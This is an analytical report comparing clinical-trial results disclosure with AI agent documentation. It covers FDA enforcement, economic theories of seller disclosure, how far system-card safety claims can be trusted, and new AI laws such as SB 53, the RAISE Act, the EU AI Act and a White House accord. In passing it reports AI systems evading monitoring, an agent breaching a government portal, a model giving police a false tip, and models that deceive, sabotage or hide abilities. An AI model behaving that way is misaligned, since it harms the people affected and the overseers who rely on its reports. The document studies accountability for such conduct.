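On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. The agency estimated that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had none.

The FDA's 29.6% and the independent tracker's 21.5% differ partly because it is difficult to decide which trials the law covers. TranspariMED explains that the agency has to look deep into a trial's files to be certain, and the FDA used a quicker search for its estimate. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA also did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested drugs and how many tested devices. Without that information, outsiders can't reconcile the two figures.

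Some recipients may have done nothing wrong. Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* says the reminders appear to have gone to sponsors with valid permission to delay and to others whose results were still in quality review. Citeline sells services to the drug industry, but the FDA itself acknowledged that some trials might be held up in review. A rough list was good enough for reminders because an unnecessary email does little harm, but fines would require a more accurate list.

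TranspariMED had suggested this approach to the FDA, and its founder, Till Bruckner, expected it to bring out hundreds of missing results. He said similar nudges from European regulators had been highly effective. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had helped petition the FDA to enforce the law, worried the effort could be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted fines.

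Apparently no one has yet published a count of how many results the reminders produced. In autumn 2026 the magazine Undark obtained a statement from the FDA, which TranspariMED quoted on November 2. The agency called the reminders its first broad, targeted email campaign and said it had used automated messages because formal cases take more staff time. It gave no figures on the response. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check which of them have since posted results.

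Even that check will leave some doubt, because some sponsors would have posted during those months without a reminder. The FDA could have avoided this problem by emailing a random half of the sponsors in March and the rest in June. A higher posting rate in the first group that spring would have been good evidence that the emails worked.

The FDA could send so many emails at low cost because ClinicalTrials.gov already listed the trials, their sponsors and their completion dates. A regulator could not do the same for agent tests today, because no registry lists them.

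### Notices that threaten a fine

The FDA can go beyond a reminder by sending a preliminary notice that identifies a trial and asks the sponsor to check its records and submit anything missing. In the notice, the agency warns of possible fines, court orders and criminal prosecution. If the results are still missing after 30 days, the agency can publish a formal notice and give the sponsor 30 more days before deciding whether to seek a fine. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, plus $10,000 a day if they continue.

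The FDA has rarely gone beyond the early steps. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, as of April 24, 2026. The number of sponsors emailed in March was more than nine times the number of preliminary notices sent in those 13 years. As of May 2026, the FDA had imposed no fines. DeVito and colleagues had estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019.

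The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, 14 years after the law, to Acceleron Pharma. The company had finished measuring the main outcome of a cancer drug trial in June 2017, missed its deadline in 2018, and ignored a preliminary notice sent in July 2020. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October 2026. If both were formal notices, the total is now at least ten.

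The few preliminary notices the FDA sent seem to have worked well. Reshma Ramachandran and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain 58 of them, 57 of which concerned missing results. Craven (2021) reports in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* that sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit the results after receiving a notice. CenterWatch puts compliance at 90%.

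Ramachandran and colleagues had no comparison group, and it is unclear why the FDA chose these trials. It may have picked sponsors that were easy to reach or likely to respond. Still, in DeVito's sample, 61% of the trials that had missed the deadline had no results in September 2019, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence that sponsors already months or years late finished within about three weeks of a letter. The FDA also sent the notices in separate waves, in 2013–2014 and from 2020, so no single outside event can explain all the responses.

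At the time, the FDA sent the notices only to the sponsor and did not publish the full set until December 2023, so they didn't work by shaming sponsors in public. Fear of a fine may have helped, although a well-informed sponsor would have known that the agency had never imposed one. Many sponsors had probably lost track of the deadline. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers, blame staff turnover, unclear responsibilities and companies that no longer exist more than deliberate concealment. Lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) add that some researchers do not know about the requirement or are thinking about their journal article instead.

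These lawyers advise the companies the FDA regulates, so they have reason to prefer an innocent explanation. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it sent the reminders, said companies "far too often" suppress unfavourable results. But a sponsor determined to hide a result would probably have held out longer than 22 days against an agency with no history of fines. Such sponsors are more likely to be among the roughly 10% that did not respond promptly, and a letter alone may not persuade them.

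In a study of 32 cases, Curtin and colleagues found that sponsors complied faster when the FDA sent a preliminary notice sooner, and faster still after a formal notice. Curtin's organisation, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, campaigns for stronger enforcement, and the sample includes only a few formal notices. A slow reply to a late letter could also be due to the trial's age rather than the letter's timing, because the people who understand the data may have left.

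Letters that work on 57 sponsors might work less well on thousands. A sponsor that receives a personal letter may assume that the FDA has opened a file on it, whereas a mass email suggests that it has not. Sponsors could also learn to ignore repeated warnings if no fine follows. The same could happen under the AI laws that now give regulators similar powers.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, can also withhold grants from researchers who have not reported earlier trials. Losing grants could matter more to universities than a fine. But Ramachandran and colleagues found no preliminary notices to federal agencies, including the NIH, even though government trials had the worst record in DeVito's study. Officials may find it awkward to enforce a rule that their own agencies break.

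### Whether reported results became more accurate

All these figures measure whether sponsors registered a trial or posted its results, not whether the results were correct. DeVito and colleagues chose not to assess quality, but cite earlier research showing that registry entries were often more complete than journal articles.

Zou and colleagues compared journal articles with the FDA's verdicts, which provides some evidence on accuracy. All the trials that the FDA considered positive were published accurately in both periods, so the important cases are the trials it did not consider positive.

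| Trials that the FDA did not judge positive | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Published, in agreement with the FDA | 12 | 5 |
| Published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |
| Not published | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 6 |

Companies left about a third of these trials unpublished before the law and none afterwards. The change in accuracy is less certain. Of the published papers on these trials, 12 of 19 agreed with the FDA before the law and 5 of 6 afterwards. Across all published trials, including positive ones, agreement rose from 84 of 91 papers to 40 of 41, which could easily be chance. Zou and colleagues calculate that overall bias fell significantly, but their estimate depends on only six later trials. If one more of those six papers had been misleading, companies would have reported 67% of the trials accurately instead of 83%.

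Turner and colleagues compared older and newer antidepressants and found signs of a similar improvement in accuracy, also in a small sample. Neither study can separate the law's effect from the effects of the journals' rule and growing public criticism of the drug industry.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a much larger change among 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the heart institute of the NIH. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the later investigators had registered their trials. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that registration left investigators less freedom to choose a favourable outcome after seeing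 the data.

If that explanation is right, many of the earlier successes resulted from selective reporting. But by 2000 heart patients were also getting better standard treatment, including drugs to lower cholesterol and blood pressure, so a new drug had less room to improve their health. Researchers may already have found the most effective treatments, and may also have run later trials more carefully in other ways, such as hiding treatment assignments better. Kaplan and Irvin found that investigators used placebo comparisons about as often in both periods, and that industry co-funding did not explain the trend. Those findings do not rule out better standard treatment or a shortage of good new ideas.

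The date is also a problem, because registration became common only after the journals' 2005 rule, and a trial published in 2001 had usually started years before the registry opened. A fall in the success rate alone can't show how many of the earlier papers were misleading. A better test would compare the outcomes investigators planned in the earlier trials with the ones they published. If many of the 17 successes came from switched outcomes, the case for registration would be much stronger.

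Regulators also put much less effort into checking accuracy than into pursuing missing results. The FDA can fine sponsors for submitting false or misleading information, as well as for submitting none. But the 58 preliminary notices that Ramachandran and colleagues obtained were all about missing information, 57 about results and one about registration. Software can find an empty results section in seconds, but to find a false result, someone has to compare the entry with the trial's data, which the registry does not contain.

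## How accurate voluntary agent documentation is likely to be

No study has measured how often agent developers' published statements are false, so any estimate has to come from indirect evidence. This includes economists' research on when sellers tell buyers the truth, whose best-known result is surprisingly optimistic.

### Why a seller might reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box. Buyers know only that the box holds between 0 and 100. The seller can stay silent or make a vague but true statement, but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six, a sensible buyer will assume there are exactly six, since a seller with seven could have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer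 will assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the exact number, even a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data but not falsify it. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out, then the second-best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling.

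In the AI Agent Index, 25 of 30 agents had no public internal safety results. The economic theory of unravelling predicts that nearly every developer would publish such results, because buyers would treat silence as bad news. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this prediction and notes that they are often strong. The prediction can fail if buyers can't check the claims, if publishing is costly, or if buyers don't treat silence as bad news, and all three problems affect agents.

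### Whether those conditions hold for agents

Grossman contrasts checkable facts, such as the weight of a diamond, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. System cards contain both kinds of statement. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) identified 56 safety claims in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and judged that outsiders could test 29 (52%) by prompting the model. Most of the others were about internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't reproduce. They counted a claim as testable if prompting could produce any relevant evidence, a looser standard than Chaudhury's, which only 21% of claims met.

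A seller can sometimes offer a warranty instead of a claim that buyers can check. Grossman's example is a car, whose build quality is hard to verify but whose breakdowns are obvious. The maker of Quillpay, the invented invoice agent, could similarly promise to refund any payment above €500 that no person had approved. The promise would be expensive for a maker that knew its product skipped the approval step. But a warranty is less useful when customers may never notice the failure, such as a leak of their data. Dranove and Jin give a similar reason why warranties are uncommon for professional services.

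Developers also have to pay for tests and for staff to write them up, and the published details may help attackers. According to the research that Dranove and Jin review, when disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain level of quality disclose. The products without disclosures then include mediocre ones as well as the worst.

Developers may also worry about helping rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an AI company that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the company publishes a warning, others can prepare defences, but a competitor may infer that it has made a breakthrough and speed up its own research. The companies furthest ahead have the most to lose, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. Ding has no data on how often this happens, and notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's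 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans.

In Grossman's example, buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples. Buyers of agents often don't know whether the developer ran a test, so a developer with terrible results can look the same as one that ran none. Milgrom avoids this problem by assuming that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no buyer of an agent can do. A duty to publish every result could discourage testing. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work suggesting that a drug company might study side effects less if it had to disclose all its findings.

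Buyers may not be suspicious enough when developers leave information out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with an experimental game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting when senders revealed nothing. Agent buyers probably get little such feedback, because serious failures are rare and may go unnoticed.

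*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the AI market. Participants could do tasks themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate them to one of ten AI systems. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, even though it left out a second measure of quality. The experimenters decided what to reveal, so the study doesn't show how people react when a seller chooses to stay silent. It does suggest that buyers struggle to guess quality without information, and that even an incomplete disclosure is useful if it is accurate.

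An AI company that doesn't disclose its safety practices may still have good ones. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, which could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with an A, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants may have stayed silent to signal that they didn't need to advertise their grade. A famous AI company could withhold its results for the same reason, but that would do little to help a buyer who needs them.

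Long documents create a further difficulty, because a buyer may be able to take in only some of the seller's data. Milgrom shows that the seller may then report only the most favourable items. If Quillpay's maker ran 40 comparable tests and the buyer had time for six, the maker would present the six best. A sceptical buyer should assume that each of the other 34 results was no better than the worst of those six. Agent developers already seem to be selective about which subjects they report on. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents in their index had published scores on capability benchmarks, such as coding tests, but often lacked published safety evaluations.

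### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that nobody can verify and that the speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether they are true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can still be informative, but the speaker will reveal only the broad range in which the truth lies. Suppose Quillpay's maker knows that 3.7% of prompt injection attacks succeed. A buyer might learn from its documentation only that the risk is "low" rather than "moderate".

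How much cheap talk reveals depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but reveals nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed. A developer and its customer are in between. Neither wants the agent to empty the customer's bank account, but the developer also wants the sale. A warning that the agent is unsuitable for large payments is more believable than praise for its safety, because the warning could lose the developer sales.

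Most statements in system cards can't be fully verified, but faking them carries some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as two ends of a continuum. A lie can damage a developer's reputation if an employee or an outside tester exposes it. The damage is greater for a specific number than for a phrase like "robust safeguards", so a developer may prefer the vague phrase even when it doesn't intend to lie. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies may attract more users by seeming trustworthy than by publishing information that users can verify.

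### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Agent documentation may be less reliable than reports of medical trials, because AI has no general equivalent of a trial registry or the FDA's files, and developers can run many quick tests and publish the best results.

The terms are also less settled than a measure like "death within 30 days", which leaves little room for interpretation. "Human oversight" could mean that someone approves every payment or that someone skims a log once a week, so two developers could sincerely make the same claim and mean quite different things.

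Products also change faster than their documents. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined the descriptions of tools that agents use and found that developers often wrote the code first and treated the description as an afterthought. A description of Quillpay's approval rule can become false with the next update, unlike a drug trial report, which describes a completed event and so isn't made false by later changes at the company.

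Other differences favour AI. A hospital can't repeat a trial of a heart drug before prescribing it, but a company can try Quillpay on fake invoices before connecting it to a bank account. Moshood and colleagues, working at a university, tested claims about two leading commercial models. Rivals and security researchers also have reasons to look for faults, and some, including Cloudflare and Transluce, have found them. This scrutiny is probably much stronger for popular products with open sign-up than for agents that run only inside corporate networks.

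A few developers also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI reported where its forecasts of model misbehaviour had failed, and Anthropic withdrew its reassuring explanation of Claude's break-ins. Publishing such results can be compatible with self-interest. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that uncertainty about the costs of disclosure can lead firms to publish unfavourable news systematically. But the public examples come mainly from a few large companies, and one candid report doesn't show that the same company has published everything else.

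Selective reporting is therefore probably at least as common in agent documentation as in medical journals, where it persists despite trial registries. False statements about visible features are probably much less common, because a single customer can quickly expose one.

Combining rates from earlier studies wouldn't turn these judgements into a meaningful percentage, because the rates measure different things. The 79% of AI claims that Chaudhury couldn't verify concerns missing evidence in AI documents, while the 31% of medical trials with a changed primary outcome concerns departures from plans in medicine. Multiplying them gives 24%, but that figure doesn't measure anything.

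### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers can show how much a reader should learn from a claim. Suppose 2,000 developers sell agents like Quillpay, and half of them have a sound process for approving large payments. Of the 1,000 with a sound process, 90% claim to have one. Of the other 1,000, 50% make the same claim through error, a loose definition of "approval" or dishonesty.

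That gives 900 true claims and 500 false ones, so a developer that makes the claim has a 64% chance (900 out of 1,400) of having a sound process, compared with 50% for all developers. Of the 600 developers that say nothing, 100 (17%) have a sound process. Silence is more informative than the claim in this example, because few developers with a sound process stay silent.

Suppose an outside auditor tests all 1,400 agents whose developers made the claim. The auditor passes 95% of those with a sound process and mistakenly passes 10% of the rest. That makes 855 correct passes and 50 mistaken ones, so a developer whose agent passes has about a 94% chance of having a sound process.

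Passing the audit is stronger evidence of a sound process than making the claim. Developers with a sound process are 1.8 times as likely as those without one to make the claim (90% against 50%), but 9.5 times as likely to pass the audit (95% against 10%). The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the chance that a developer has a sound process.

| Assumptions | After a claim | After silence | After a claim and a passed audit |
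|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64% | 17% | 94% |
| Only 20% of developers have a sound process | 31% | 5% | 81% |
| 85% of developers without one make the claim | 51% | 40% | 91% |
| 10% of developers without one make the claim | 90% | 10% | 99% |
| Only 60% of developers with one make the claim | 55% | 44% | 92% |
| The audit passes half of those without one | 64% | 17% | 77% |

A vague claim is like the third row because almost any developer can make it, so readers learn almost nothing from it. A specific claim that customers can easily check is more like the fourth. The fifth row could apply where many careful developers stay silent for security reasons or because they lack the staff to write reports, which would make silence only weak evidence of a problem.

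The second row makes it hard to give a single estimate, because nobody knows what share of agent developers have sound practices, and surveys of published documents can't measure it. Two reasonable readers could start from estimates of 20% and 50%, see the same claim, and end up at 31% and 64%.

The last row shows why the auditor's incentives matter. Dranove and Jin describe how garages that test car emissions may pass failing cars, because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Shopping around for auditors has a similar effect even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each developer hires three auditors, whose errors are independent, and publishes only passing results. A developer without a sound process then has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9³), and the 94% in the original example falls to about 87%.

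Readers often can't tell whether something like this has happened. *Audit Cards* (Staufer et al.) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Seventeen scored zero for information on how the evaluators were selected and paid.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. If Quillpay's documents mention only single payments and the auditor therefore tests only those, the auditor will also miss the problem with batches. The audit would then add much less than the table suggests.

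### How far to trust each type of statement

Statements about checkable product features are the most likely to be true. The closest measurement comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). MCP is a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and the agent's model uses each tool's description to decide whether to call it. Shi and colleagues used an AI-based checker to compare 19,200 descriptions with the underlying code, and it found that 9.93% didn't match. Overclaiming was especially common, and a small share of servers accounted for most of the mismatches. Some descriptions were probably out of date.

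The 9.93% includes descriptions that were too vague or that left out a side effect, such as storing a user's searches, so it isn't a rate of false statements. The checker can also make mistakes. Product pages from a large agent vendor are probably more accurate than these descriptions, since many more people read them and can complain, but small vendors' pages may be no better.

Broad claims about behaviour deserve less trust than claims about features. Moshood and colleagues took 97 harmful requests, reworded them in various ways and tried the 1,836 resulting prompts on both models. They found exceptions to six of the nine claims that could properly be tested by checking whether the models refused. Yet the models refused more than 95% of the original requests, and human reviewers confirmed only 19 exceptions. The claims therefore mostly described typical behaviour well, but they were false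 if read to mean that the models always behaved that way.

Some of the exceptions are also debatable. For example, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs" when discussing one bias test. Moshood and colleagues counted as a counterexample a list of racial slurs that the model gave in reply to a different kind of prompt. Their automated graders had flagged 312 possible exceptions, so without human review the system cards would have looked far less accurate. The researchers tested models, and an agent with tools could behave differently.

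A published test score is probably an accurate record of what the developer measured, apart from occasional errors such as OpenAI's misconfigured health tests. Inventing a score would usually require several employees to keep quiet, and choosing which tests to publish is easier and safer. A score is a much less reliable guide to how the agent will perform for a customer, because the developer may have tested another version or left out worse results. It is more trustworthy if the developer committed to the test in advance or an outsider has reproduced the result.

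A statement about internal process, such as "we review every high-risk action", is best read as a description of company policy. The writer may well be sincere but often relies on reports from other teams, and policies have gaps. Staff at a Copenhagen hospital ticked checklist items that nobody had said aloud, and METR found ways in which OpenAI's agents could avoid monitoring. Such statements are probably accurate about what the company intends but only moderately reliable about what happens every day. A dated figure for the share of actions reviewed is more useful than a general assurance because someone inside or outside the company could later prove it wrong.

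**Promises** deserve little trust unless outsiders can see whether the developer has kept them. Only about 7% of the researchers who had offered to share their data did so when asked. AI companies may do better when a promise is specific, public and due soon. In September 2026, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misalignment and published it 11 days later, while journalists were paying close attention. A promise to report all future incidents is much harder to keep, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company has broken it.

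**Claims of no incidents** are the least reliable, even from an honest developer. "We have had no serious incidents" usually means the company hasn't found any, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own. The claim has some value if the developer states which logs it searched, for what period and how.

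## Laws, audits and penalties that now apply to AI disclosures

Some laws now require AI developers to publish safety information, and others penalise false claims that companies make voluntarily. The table shows the main laws as of December 2026 and a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Instrument | Companies covered | Who can check | Maximum penalty | Model or agent |
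|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Mainly the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | State financial regulator | $1 million, more for repeat violations | Mainly the model |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly the model |
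| White House Accord | Six companies | Auditors the companies hire | None | The model's behaviour in training and use |
| Consumer protection law | Nearly all companies | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Depends on the law | Any claim, including those about agents |

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually falls outside the first three, however much its agent can do.

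### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above the law's threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

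A large developer must publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it measures dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer decides what the framework says but must then follow it. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

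SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most failures of AI agents are far smaller. If the maker of Quillpay, the invented invoice agent, falsely claimed that a person approved every large payment, the law would not apply, because the maker has not trained a frontier model and the likely losses are too low. Even OpenAI or Anthropic could probably change an agent's tools, memory or permissions without publishing a new report, as long as the model stayed substantially the same.

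SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the ban includes misleading statements, it could in principle apply to a developer that published only its favourable results on, for example, bioweapons. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several ways legislators softened the bill before passing it. One is an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which would probably cover an honest error in a test score.

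Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services after discovering it, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 therefore probably didn't require OpenAI to report its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, or Anthropic to report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Because the 15 days start only at discovery, a company with poor monitoring could also go months without having to report anything.

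Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary of the reports that doesn't name the companies. Outsiders therefore can't compare a developer's incident reports with its system cards.

Nobody has to audit these documents, but developers must keep some evidence for investigators. For example, a developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under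 SB 53 but apparently faces no fine for ignoring them.

Only a developer's own staff could contradict many of the statements in its system card. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities that the company has broken this law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. But these protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also protected contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. An engineer on a product team who knew that an agent's published results were false might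 have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said the framework required special safeguards at that level in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

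OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

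Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The complaint was possible because OpenAI had published its framework. People with no inside access compared it with the system card and found an apparent departure, much as Goldacre and colleagues did with medical trials. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided what the rule meant. A court could disagree with its interpretation, and SB 53's good-faith exception might not help OpenAI, because it applies to misleading statements and not to a failure to follow the framework. Developers could avoid such disputes by writing clearer frameworks, or by writing ones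 too vague for anyone to show a breach.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and OpenAI does not appear to have paid any penalty over the complaint.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the act with California's SB 53. Both states have two tiers of duties. In New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, and the largest must also publish risk frameworks and follow them. The law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* puts it, so a developer can't avoid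 it just by having its offices elsewhere.

Hochul's office announced a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. It also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, which may be a more important difference. It could, for example, specify what a summary of test results must contain. Without such rules, the scope of the US law on medical trial results stayed unclear for about ten years. But the New York rules will cover only frontier models and their developers.

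### The EU's rules and Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Suppliers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

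Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and access to a model, which it can test itself or through independent experts it appoints. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable right. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission appears to have issued no fines so far, but its powers are only four months old.

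The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined and must show compliance in other ways. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and generally have independent evaluators test the model. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model to the authorities within five days of learning of the model's role, but the owner of the affected system might still hear about the breach much later.

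The safety chapter comes closer to covering agents than SB 53 does, because it calls for signatories to test a model with tools and scaffolding similar to those it will have in use. But only the AI Office is sure to receive a report, since signatories have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so customers may learn little more than before. Separate duties for high-risk systems will cover agents built for purposes such as screening job applicants, but these duties do not apply yet.

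### Six companies and their auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls:

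1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

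The original text had no dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

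The accord fits the problems with agents better than the state laws do, because an agent that breaks into a website has accessed a system in an unintended way even if nobody is hurt. But companies can ignore the accord much more easily because it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

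Each company also hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the usual system, though a large accounting or security firm may have more of a reputation to protect. Until the auditors publish something, a buyer who learns that a company has an external auditor can conclude only that it has signed a contract with one.

The White House can still apply pressure. When its AI task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC has long taken action against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, and it could try to treat broken safety pledges the same way.

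### Investigations under consumer protection law

US law already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The prohibition covers both voluntary and required claims, which makes it the broadest instrument in the table. It could apply to a false statement about Quillpay's approval rule or to a small vendor's claim that its browser agent resists prompt injection.

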